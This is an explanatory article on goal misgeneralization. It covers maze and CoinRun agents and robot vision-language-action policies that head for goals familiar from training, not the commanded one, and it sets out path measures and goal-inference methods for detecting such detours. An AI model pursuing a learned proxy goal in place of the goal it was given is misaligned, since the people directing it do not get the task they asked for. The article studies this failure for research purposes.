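# Detours toward familiar training goals: what an agent's path reveals beyond its endpoint

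## The commanded goal, the learned default and what the endpoint leaves out

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Many policies also take a goal as input, such as a target position, a picture of the desired end state, or a written instruction. Developers train such a policy on a limited set of goals and then give it a new one, hoping it will generalize. The agent may go straight to the new goal, or it may set off toward an old one, pass through a place familiar from training, pause, or correct itself late. Researchers use such detours as evidence about what the agent learned in training.

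The commanded goal is the one the agent receives in the current episode. The learned default is the behaviour or destination that training made habitual, and it can appear under any command or with none. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a robot policy with an empty instruction turned on a stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another, and its training demonstrations contained both tasks. A rollout is one run of the agent from start to finish, and its trace is the step-by-step record of positions, actions and, where available, the probability of each action.

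*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of tests for robot policies, defines a task as an instruction l, an environment e and a success predicate G, which assigns 1 to states that satisfy the instruction and 0 to all others. At each step t, the policy draws an action from the distribution π(· | o_t, l), where o_t is the current observation. The instruction is therefore available at every step, but the action need not depend on it, since a policy that acts on o_t alone still has this form.

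### The cheese in the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a neural network trained to steer a simulated mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the reward came from reaching the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put it in random places, the mouse still found its way through the maze, but it went to the upper right corner. That corner is a habitual goal location, a place where the goal usually was during training. The cheese in the image serves as this agent's command, since it receives no typed one.

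The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random spots inside a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, yet they went on using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. (Later researchers opened up one of these maze networks to look for the cause.)

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation, earns little reward, and appears to optimize something other than the reward of its training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers learning systems of any kind. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well with no tuning.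 Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

1. The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition excludes failures of capability. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, which is goal misgeneralization. The agent got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view upside down, but that is a failure of capability.

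The definition concerns only behaviour. It doesn't require the network to represent a goal or "desire" one, so the mouse's run to the corner qualifies whatever produced it. The definition also suits fairly clear-cut cases. A mouse that walks most of the way to the corner, then turns around and fetches the cheese has done the intended task, though badly, and the definition doesn't clearly cover this behaviour.

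### Why training leaves the two goals indistinguishable

In the training mazes, the cheese is always in the corner, so the reward cannot favour a policy that seeks the cheese over one that seeks the corner. Which policy the network learns depends on other influences on learning, such as which feature it picks up more easily.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact, using a similar cheese maze. Call the intended goal R and the stand-in, or proxy, R̃. Write V for the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards that a policy π can expect in a maze layout θ. A layout fails to distinguish the two goals if

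argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

that is, if every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. Training on such layouts gives no signal against going to the corner.

A few training layouts in which the two goals differ may not be enough to stop an agent from learning to head for the corner. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the goals differ in a share α of the layouts. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those layouts and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the corner policy is within that margin and training can end with it.

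This result shows what can happen, though a little variety in training sometimes makes it much less likely. Langosco and colleagues ran a second experiment in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

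The learned default is also hard to identify in CoinRun. The coin had always stood next to a wall, so "move right" and "go to the wall" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. Telling them apart required a situation in which they predicted different behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which favours "move right".

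### Robot policies and the LIBERO tasks

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. Many of the tests use a family of simulated table-top tasks that began with *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). *LIBERO* has 130 tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human operators recorded by remote control. Its original purpose was to study how robots learn one task after another. Researchers now mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

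*LangForce* (2026) compared a normal VLA on these suites with a policy that saw the images but never the instruction:

| Suite | The ten tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put one of two identical bowls, picked out by its location, on a plate | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Pick up and place a different object each time | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Goal | Do different things with the same objects in the same layout | 97.4% | 9.8% |
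| Long | Carry out longer tasks | 92.0% | 86.0% |

On three of the suites, the scene identifies the task, so a policy can score about 90% without any instruction. Only Goal requires the instruction, because its ten tasks share one scene.

Even there, a policy can use the instruction in the wrong way. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the demonstrations for one instruction usually follow nearly the same path. If the instruction alone almost determines the demonstrated movement, adding the scene barely changes the best prediction. A policy that finds the bowl in the image and a policy that looks up the usual bowl movement therefore fit the demonstrations equally well, just as going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward in training.

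Later benchmarks separate the commanded goal from the learned default. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In one example, the policy was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup from the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* either swaps the objects' positions while keeping the original instruction or changes the task in the original scene. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on the Object suite. Its success rate was 98.6% on the original tasks, 18.2% after the objects were swapped and 11.0% on the changed tasks. A scripted controller with access to the true object positions completed 90 of 100 changed-task episodes, so the tasks were feasible.

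Chen and colleagues note that the evaluation code released with *LIBERO-PRO* read the instruction from a file name, so on the changed tasks the policy received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task. They corrected this before running their tests, but a low score from the uncorrected code may only show that the policy never received the new instruction.

### What a success score leaves out

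Chen and colleagues count a LIBERO rollout as a success if the predicate holds when the episode ends. Touching the right object first does not count. This is a sensible way to check whether the agent completed the task, but a poor way to study how it did so.

Suppose a mouse is in a small maze where the corridor forks four steps from the start. The cheese is eight steps along one branch, and the mouse's habitual corner is ten steps along the other. One mouse goes directly to the cheese in 12 steps. A second goes to the corner first, walks back to the fork and then reaches the cheese, after 32 steps. Both score 1. A third mouse turns toward the cheese, reverses after five steps and ends in the corner, and a fourth goes straight to the corner. Both score 0. Someone studying the old goal would group the second mouse with the third, because each path shows both destinations, but the score puts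 them in different groups.

Robot data contain the same pattern. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records where the gripper first closes as well as whether the task succeeds. A trial counts as a "reach" if the first close, or the first contact in tasks without grasping, is on the requested object. When objects were moved from their training positions, the VLA SmolVLA had a success rate of 0.0% on both the Object and Spatial suites. Its reach rate was also 0.0% on Object, but it was 88.8% on Spatial.

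In the same study, π0.5 reached the requested object in 75.8% of 500 episodes on the Goal suite with moved objects and succeeded in 33.2%. That makes 379 reaches and 166 successes, so in at least 213 episodes the arm reached the right object but still failed the task. These totals are not enough to tell whether it then dropped the object, carried it to its old destination or did something else.

Successes after a wrong start are rarer in these data, but they do occur. When the researchers moved the target by 20 to 30 cm, π0.5 reached it first in 22 of 40 episodes and succeeded in 23, so at least one success followed a first grasp elsewhere. An older model, π0, never reached the moved object first in 500 Object episodes but still completed one of them. Both counts of such successes come from comparing totals, and the true count for π0.5 could be higher.

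An agent can also reach the commanded goal by luck. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a CoinRun policy that ignores the coin would hit it by chance. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin had never moved during training. So the coin seems to have attracted the agents somewhat, even though they generally ran past it.

Five kinds of evidence that are in a trace but missing from the score matter most. The initial heading is the direction of the first part of the path, compared with the directions of the commanded goal and the habitual goal location. A visit is a pass through the habitual location, or a stop there, when the commanded goal is elsewhere. Hesitation covers pauses, reversals and near-even action probabilities, usually around the decision point, where the best route to the commanded goal separates from the route to the habitual location.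 Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path to the commanded goal divided by the length of the path taken. For the mouse that went by way of the corner, it is 12/32, or about 0.38. A late correction is a turn toward the commanded goal after a stretch of movement toward the habitual location.

The effect of a new instruction can depend on the step at which it arrives. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) estimated how strongly a new instruction, substituted mid-rollout, would still move the action toward the new task. For π0.5 the ratio was 0.93 at the start, close to full effect. It had dropped to 0.01 by step 20 and recovered to 0.45 by step 60. A command's influence can apparently fall quickly and partly recover later, and neither change can be seen in an endpoint score.

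### Three views of the path

On the first view, the commanded goal and the learned default compete within the same rollout. Both influence the agent's actions, and detours, pauses and late turns in its path mark where their relative influence changes.

On the second view, the agent selects one familiar behaviour and carries it out. Sensory feedback adjusts the movement along the way, so a bend or correction in the path need not involve a second goal.

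On the third view, the cause of a path cannot be identified from the path alone, because different mechanisms can produce the same movements. A robot arm that returns to where an object used to be may be repeating the task that the scene suggests, going to a location tied to the object's name, or failing to find the object in the image.

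## Five measurements of a path, and how to infer a goal from part of it

Testing these views requires turning a trace into numbers that any researcher could compute in the same way. All the measures below use the same example. An agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Its commanded goal c is at (8,0), eight squares to the right, and its habitual goal location h is at (0,8), eight squares up. The agent goes up 4, right 8 and down 4, reaching the commanded goal in 16 steps instead of the 8 that a direct path takes.

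The agent's position after t steps is p_t, the whole rollout has T steps, and d(x, y) is the fewest steps between squares x and y. On this grid, d is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. In a maze, it is the length of the shortest open route, which must be computed from the map.

### Heading error

Heading error comes from the water maze, a pool in which a rat or mouse swims until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. Researchers compare the direction in which the animal sets off with the direction of the platform. For an agent with two possible destinations, it makes sense to compute the angle for both:

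heading error toward g after k steps = angle between (p_k − p_0) and (g − p_0)

An error of 0° means the agent set off straight toward g, and 180° means it set off directly away from g. After four steps, the example agent's error is 90° for the commanded goal and 0° for the habitual location.

The main weakness is the choice of k. After eight steps the agent is at (4,4), and both errors are 45°. After twelve steps the error is 27° for the commanded goal and 63° for the habitual location. The same path can therefore favour either goal or neither, depending on k, so a researcher who chooses k after looking at the data can determine the result.

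Straight-line angles also work poorly when movement is restricted. If the researcher recomputes the error at every step from the agent's current position and direction, the error toward the commanded goal grows from 27° to 76° along the stretch to the right, even though each step brings the agent one step nearer. The problem is worse in a maze, where the shortest route to the cheese may begin by leading away from it, so it is better to compare the agent's direction with the first stretch of that route. If the two goals lie in nearly the same direction from the start, heading error can't distinguish them.

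### Visits and proximity

A visit needs a radius r around the habitual location:

visit = 1 if the smallest d(p_t, h) over the rollout is at most r, and 0 otherwise

The result is a yes or no for each rollout, or a percentage over many, with r in steps or metres. Navigation researchers already use nearly the same formula for the commanded goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the oracle success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent enters the goal's radius at any step. Ordinary success requires the agent to stop within that radius, which is typically 3 metres. The survey attributes a large gap between the two rates to difficulty learning when to stop. An agent with a learned default may instead have crossed the commanded goal on its way to somewhere else.

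The example agent gets closest to the habitual location at (0,4), four steps away. With r = 3 it made no visit, and with r = 4 it did. With r = 8 every rollout counts as a visit, because the start itself is eight steps from h. The radius therefore has to be fixed in advance and reported. (Even a clear visit may only mean that the place was on the way, which is why researchers need matched control locations.)

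Water-maze researchers have a measure that avoids the radius, the animal's average distance from the platform over the trial:

mean distance to g = (1/T) Σ d(p_t, g), summed over t = 1 to T

On a direct run, the agent's mean distance is 3.5 steps to the commanded goal and 12.5 to the habitual location h. On the 16-step path, the means are 6.75 and 9.25. The detour is clear from these averages, even though the agent never got within three steps of h. Averages don't capture the order of events, so an early approach and a late one can give the same average.

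### Hesitation

There are three common ways to measure hesitation, usually within a stated distance of the decision point:

- dwell time = the number of steps at which p_t = p_{t−1}, or the same in seconds
- reversals = the number of moves in the opposite direction to the move just before
- action entropy at step t = −Σ π(a | o_t, c) log₂ π(a | o_t, c), summed over the possible actions a

Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, 1 if it splits evenly between two actions, and 2 if it splits evenly among all four. A 90/10 split between two actions gives 0.47.

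In the example, dwell time and reversals are both zero. The agent goes up and later comes down, but this doesn't count as a reversal because it makes eight moves to the right in between. Computing entropy requires the policy's action probabilities, not just the agent's positions. Suppose that at (0,4) the policy assigned 50% probability to moving up and 50% to moving right. The entropy there is 1 bit, and the policy is split between the two destinations, because moving up leads only toward the habitual location and moving right leads only toward the commanded goal.

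Now suppose that at (4,4) the policy gave 50% to right and 50% to down. The entropy is again 1 bit, but both moves lie on shortest routes to the commanded goal, so the policy isn't split between destinations. Entropy's main weakness as a measure of hesitation is that it doesn't distinguish these two cases. A simple fix is to sum the probabilities of all actions that shorten the route to c, and separately of those that shorten the route to h. The two totals are 0.5 and 0.5 at (0,4), and 1 and 0 at (4,4).

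A more practical weakness of dwell time is that it depends on the speed below which a robot arm counts as "not moving", since a real arm is never perfectly still. Slow hardware and software delays also produce pauses, which is one reason the causes of hesitation need separate tests.

### Path efficiency and SPL

The formula for path efficiency is:

efficiency = d(p_0, c) / max(T, d(p_0, c))

The ratio has no unit. The maximum in the denominator keeps it from exceeding 1 when an agent stops at the near edge of the goal's radius. The example path scores 8/16 = 0.5. A path that included a full visit to the habitual location would take 24 steps and score 8/24 ≈ 0.33.

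*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) turned this ratio into the standard score for navigation, success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path and p_i is the length of the path taken. The paper describes 0.5 as a good level in reasonably complex environments the agent has not seen before. An agent that doesn't know a building has to search it, and that search can explain an efficiency of 0.5 without an old goal.

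SPL is a poor measure of detours because it mixes failures with inefficient successes. *SmallPlan* (2025), a paper on robot planning, gives the standard illustration. SPL is 0.5 if half the episodes succeed by the shortest path and half fail, and it is also 0.5 if all of them succeed but take twice the necessary distance. On the grid, ten runs along the 16-step path get the same score as five direct runs and five that end at the habitual location. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* suggests also reporting the distribution of the ratio, and the distribution is much more informative about detours than the average.

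Even for a single successful run, efficiency does not show where the agent took the extra steps. An agent that goes down 4, right 8 and up 4 also scores 0.5, but it never gets closer to the habitual location than it was at the start.

Two measures from computer-mouse tracking add the direction. A person moves a cursor from a starting point to one of two answers on the screen, and researchers draw a straight line from the start to the chosen answer. Maximum deviation is the largest distance between the actual path and that line, and area under the curve is the area enclosed between them. Both are positive if the path bends toward the other answer and negative if it bends away. If we treat the habitual location as the other answer, the example path has a maximum deviation of 4 squares and an area of 32, while its mirror image has values of −4 and −32. Mouse-tracking researchers have argued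 at length about whether such a bend reflects a blend of goals. Both measures assume that the straight line was available, so walls and obstacles make them unreliable.

SPL has two other limitations for comparing robots or routes. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL doesn't penalize pausing or pivoting, since neither lengthens the path, and that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that takes a corner wide to keep its speed loses efficiency even though it isn't detouring toward an old goal. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that long routes leave more room for sloppiness than short ones, and concludes that SPL can't be compared across sets of routes with very different shortest lengths. Eight extra steps lower efficiency to 0.5 on an 8-step route but only to 0.83 on a 40-step route, so it is safer to report the number of extra steps beside the ratio.

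### The last turn toward the commanded goal

A late correction has a time and a place. One definition uses the remaining distance:

t* = the last step t at which d(p_t, c) ≥ d(p_{t−1}, c)

After step t*, every step brings the agent nearer to the commanded goal, c. The time of the turn is t* in steps, or t*/T as a fraction of the rollout, and its place is the agent's position p at step t*. In the example, the distance to c rises from 8 to 12 over the first four steps and then falls at each of the remaining twelve, so t* is 4, a quarter of the way through, and the turn is at (0,4). The turn counts as a correction because the agent had been approaching the habitual location until then.

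Someone watching the path might instead place the turn after step 12, when the agent, at (8,4), stops going right, starts going down and faces the commanded goal for the first time. Both answers are reasonable, but they are eight steps apart. A definition based on distance is also sensitive to noise, since one stray move at step 15 would reset t* to 15. Researchers can require the movement away from the goal to last for some minimum number of steps, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose.

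Rollouts in which the agent never corrects have no t*. If a researcher drops them and averages the rest, an agent that corrects early in one rollout out of ten looks better than one that corrects somewhat later every time. Researchers should therefore report the share of rollouts with a correction alongside the average.

The table compares the example with a direct run, with its mirror image (down 4, right 8, up 4) and with a full visit (up 8, right 8, down 8).

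| Measure | Direct | Example | Mirror image | Full visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Heading error toward c after 4 steps | 0° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Heading error toward h after 4 steps | 90° | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| Closest approach to h, in steps | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Reversals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path efficiency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Maximum deviation toward h, in squares | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
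| Last step not toward c | none | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Maximum deviation separates all four routes here, but only because the grid is open. Efficiency and the last turn don't distinguish the example from its mirror image, and heading error after four steps doesn't distinguish the example from the full visit.

### From wasted steps to odds

An observer may want to know which goal best fits the path so far, before the agent has arrived anywhere. The usual approach assumes that an agent pursuing a goal mostly takes short routes to it. A goal then becomes less likely as the path wastes more steps on the way to it. The steps wasted with respect to goal g are the steps already taken, plus the fewest still needed, minus the fewest needed from the start:

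w_g(t) = t + d(p_t, g) − d(p_0, g)

The likelihood of the path so far, given that g is the goal, is then proportional to exp(−b · w_g(t)). The constant b expresses how closely the agent sticks to short routes. If b is 0, the path carries no information about the goal, and if b is very large, a single wasted step practically rules a goal out. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior probability of its goal gives the odds. With b = 0.5 and equal priors, the example runs as follows:

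| After step | Position | Wasted toward c | Wasted toward h | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0,4) | 8 | 0 | 55 to 1 for the habitual goal |
| 8 | (4,4) | 8 | 8 | level |
| 12 | (8,4) | 8 | 16 | 55 to 1 for the commanded goal |
| 16 | (8,0) | 8 | 24 | about 3,000 to 1 for the commanded goal |

Every move on this path takes the agent closer to one goal and farther from the other, which changes the odds between them by a factor of exp(2b), or about 2.7.

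The odds of 55 to 1 depend heavily on b. With b = 0.1, the same four steps upward give odds of only 2.2 to 1. A researcher can estimate b from rollouts where the goal is not in doubt, such as those with the commanded goal at its usual place. The odds also depend on the prior: if the commanded goal starts out nine times as likely as the habitual one, the odds at (0,4) are about 6 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

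### Fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

The calculation above assumes that the agent has one goal throughout. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked what happens without that assumption. Their example is a woman walking down the street who pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may still be heading for the same place by an erratic path, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter.

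Inverse planning means working backward from actions to the goal that would have produced them. Baker and colleagues first model the forward direction: in each position, an agent with a given goal chooses among its moves with probabilities that favour the cheaper routes. Bayes' rule then turns the observed moves into a probability for each goal. They built three versions, one for each explanation of the woman's behaviour:

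- The fixed-goal model has one goal throughout, so it can only treat a detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model adds a probability that the goal changes after any action.
- The subgoal model keeps the final goal constant but allows a place to reach on the way.

On the example path, under the fixed-goal model, the habitual goal is more likely until step 8 and the commanded goal is more likely afterwards. At step 8 the agent was halfway along a straight stretch to the right, and it did not change direction there. The balance changed only because the evidence from four steps right had cancelled the evidence from four steps up.

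Applying a changing-goal model to the finished path shows that the agent most likely switched goals at step 4. If the agent was heading to h for the first four steps and to c from then on, it wasted no steps. Moving the switch one step earlier or later adds two wasted steps and makes the path 2.7 times less likely. Assuming a single switch from h to c, the probability that it happened at step 4 is about 47%, and the probability that it happened at steps 3 to 5 is about 81%.

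This requires assuming that goals can switch, with some probability s after each step. A switch at step 4 explains the path better than a fixed commanded goal if s is above about 1.8%. With s = 5% it is better by about 2.9 to 1, which is hardly decisive. When the same model is used live, without data from later steps, it favours the commanded goal only from step 7 if s is 5%, and from step 5 if s is 25%. So anyone who reports when an agent "changed its goal" should also report the assumed switching rate and whether the model had access to the rest of the path.

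Under the subgoal model, the commanded goal was the final goal all along, and the agent went by way of some other square. Any of the nine squares from (0,4) to (8,4), taken as the subgoal, would account for all 16 steps with no waste, so the path gives no reason to prefer one over another. The habitual location isn't one of them because the agent never reached it. If the agent had gone all the way there, that location would be a candidate, along with the rest of the top row.

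Baker and colleagues compared their models with the judgments of human observers. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated the goals whenever the animation paused. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the dot had in mind at an earlier point. The researchers also tested a simple heuristic that looks only at the most recent move. These are the average correlations with people's ratings:

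| Model | Rating the goal during the path | Rating an earlier point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

For judgments made during the path, most trials hardly distinguished the models. The differences came mainly from a few mazes with a gap in a wall. If the dot went around the wall and then moved in a way that suited goals A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot bound for B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equally. In the retrospective task, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because both, by design, assign the same goal to every point of a finished path.

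These correlations are evidence about observers, since the researchers scripted every path. The changing-goal model fit best because people readily attribute a change of mind to a dot that turns. A researcher who watches a robot arm swerve will tend to make the same inference, whether or not anything inside the policy changed. The instructions may also have affected people's judgments. In the second experiment, people heard that scientists were unsure how the creatures decide where to go, and the best-fitting models assumed noisier agents.

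### Goal recognition by cost difference

Computer scientists reached similar formulas from the side of automated planning. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute two costs for each possible goal G: that of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and that of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between them, Δ, sets the odds of observing O:

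Δ(G, O) = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

The constant β has the same role as b above. An ordinary planning program can compute both costs, so nobody has to list in advance the plans an agent might follow.

Their own example is a warning for anyone studying detours. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, and eventually reaches E by an indirect path. Until step 3 the most likely goals are A, B and C. After step 7 they are D and C, and only after step 11 is it E alone. The agent was pursuing E throughout. A sequence of changing verdicts can therefore come from one goal and a roundabout path. (An earlier version of the method accepted only goals for which the path was optimal, and would have ruled out all six.)

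In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) simplify the calculation for movement on a map by replacing the second cost with the cost of the shortest route. This gives the wasted steps defined above. They prove that the two versions agree except when every shortest route to a goal includes the observed positions.

The example contains this exception. The only shortest route to the habitual location is straight up, through the squares that the agent crossed. Avoiding any of them adds two steps, so at (0,4) Δ for the habitual goal is 8 − 10 = −2 in the original version and 0 in the simplified one. For the commanded goal it is 8 in both. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the habitual goal are 41 to 1 in the original version and 28 to 1 in the simplified one, compared with 55 to 1 with the plain exponential. The habitual goal is ahead in all three, but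 the exact odds are not very reliable as degrees of confidence.

Masters and Sardina also show that the ranking of the goals depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. In the formula for wasted steps, the number of steps taken so far, t, is the same for every goal, so it drops out of the comparison. They describe a traveller who wanders around an airport terminal, buying a newspaper and getting coffee. To rank the possible gates, an observer needs to know only where the traveller came in and where the traveller is now.

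This saves work for airport security, but it discards most of what a study of detours examines. The odds are even whether an agent reaches (4,4) by going up and then right or by going right and then up. If an agent walked to the habitual location and back to the start, the odds would return to their starting values. A fixed-goal method of this kind can rank destinations halfway through a run, but studying the path also requires the measures from the trace.

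Masters and Sardina also offer a less arbitrary way to set the radius for a visit. Their radius of maximum probability is the distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to be the most likely. With two goals at these positions, the habitual location is the more likely goal whenever the agent is fewer than eight steps from it. The agent crosses that boundary with its first step upward, so the radius is much too large for what most people would call a visit, but it does show how early such a method identifies one goal as more likely.

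Goals with many equally short routes cause a further difficulty. Suppose there were a third goal at (8,8). Going up 4 wastes no steps toward either this goal or the habitual location, so the wasted-step rule ranks the two equally. But only 495 of the 12,870 shortest routes to (8,8) begin with four moves up, so an agent choosing one of the shortest routes at random would start this way about 4% of the time. An agent taking the shortest route to the habitual location would always start this way. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge the underlying approximation, which counts only one optimal plan for each goal and doesn't add up the alternatives.

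All of these methods also assume that the agent is more or less rational. Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* reports that leading systems give counter-intuitive results even when the observed agent is only slightly suboptimal, and proposes a measure of the agent's expected suboptimality to deal with this. A trained policy in an unfamiliar setting may well be suboptimal for reasons unrelated to any goal.

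### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a goal is a good description of the behaviour at all, before asking which goal it is. They define a device as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left", and an agent as something we describe by what it optimizes. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well.

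Their test computes how likely the observed path τ is under a mixture of many possible devices, and how likely it is under a mixture of agents with many possible goals. With equal priors for the two mixtures, the probability of an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

In the grid experiments, a device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent takes one of the best moves toward its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The test averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1.

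Langosco and colleagues built the test into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The definition keeps the low-reward condition and also requires the policy's paths to be more likely, on average, under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of scripted path. In the table, a lower −log p means the path is more likely under that mixture.

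| Scripted path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar start, random moves unless the path meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separated purposeful paths from mostly random ones, but it gave the path to the old position and the path to the new one the same probability of coming from an agent. Telling those two apart requires the reward or the probabilities of the individual goals within the agent mixture. The paths were also the easiest possible cases, because simple scripts rather than a trained network produced them, and every purposeful path went straight to a single destination.

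It is harder to infer a goal from a mixed path. Orseau and colleagues allowed for such paths with a prior under which an agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Langosco and colleagues left out goal switching. When the formulas of Orseau and colleagues are applied to the 16-step example, with c and h as the only possible goals, the result depends heavily on whether switching is allowed. Without switching, the path has a probability of about 1 in 190 million under the agent mixture and 1 in 30 million under the device mixture, so the probability that an agent produced it is only about 13%, although the path ends exactly at the commanded goal. With switching, the single hypothesis "h until step 4, then c" contributes about 1 in 560,000 to the agent mixture, and the probability of an agent rises to at least 98%.

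Oddly, the calculation without switching also gives the habitual goal, h, exactly the same likelihood as the commanded goal, c. Twelve of the 16 moves are good moves toward c and four are bad, while the counts are reversed for h. The likelihoods are equal because averaging evenly over all values of ε treats an agent that usually moves away from its goal as just as plausible as one that usually moves toward it. A prior that gives more weight to small ε would favour the commanded goal.

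Langosco and colleagues consider the test limited in practice because a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. On a grid, the possible goals are the squares. For a robot arm that works from camera images, someone would first have to decide which goals to include and whether the arm can switch goals along the way.

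## First view: the path shows two goals competing

On the first view, training leaves a policy with several tendencies, each directed at its own goal, and the agent's situation determines how strong each one is. For a commanded goal c and a habitual location h, a simple version is

log-odds of moving toward c rather than h from position s = A_c(s) − A_h(s)

where A_c and A_h are the strengths of the two attractions. If they are equal, the agent is as likely to go one way as the other. If A_c is larger by 2, it moves toward c about 88% of the time. The strengths can change as the agent moves, so its path can bend or turn back although the command stays the same.

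A more conventional kind of competition wouldn't produce such turns. Suppose an agent can have only one of two rewards, R_c or R_h, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. It prefers c if

R_c · γ^d(s,c) > R_h · γ^d(s,h)

In a maze without loops, each step along the corridor before the fork brings the agent one step closer to both goals, so the ratio of their values stays the same. After the fork, each step toward the preferred goal makes it more attractive relative to the other. This agent therefore never has a reason to turn back. Competition between the goals can explain a late correction only if the strength of each goal's pull depends on more than walking distance.

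### Predicting where the mouse goes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares in the upper right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often steered the mouse to that corner instead. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives an image of the whole maze at every step.

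The network has no memory, so its action probabilities at a given square in a maze are the same whichever route the mouse took to get there. Any change of direction has to come from the mouse's new position in the picture or from chance, since the network samples its actions from those probabilities.

These mazes have no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares, and the decision point is a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square and we can't learn anything about the choice from the rollout. The researchers ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training block, which left 5,239 rollouts.

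The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. To do better, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They used three distances as features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. On mazes held back from the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time.

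| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
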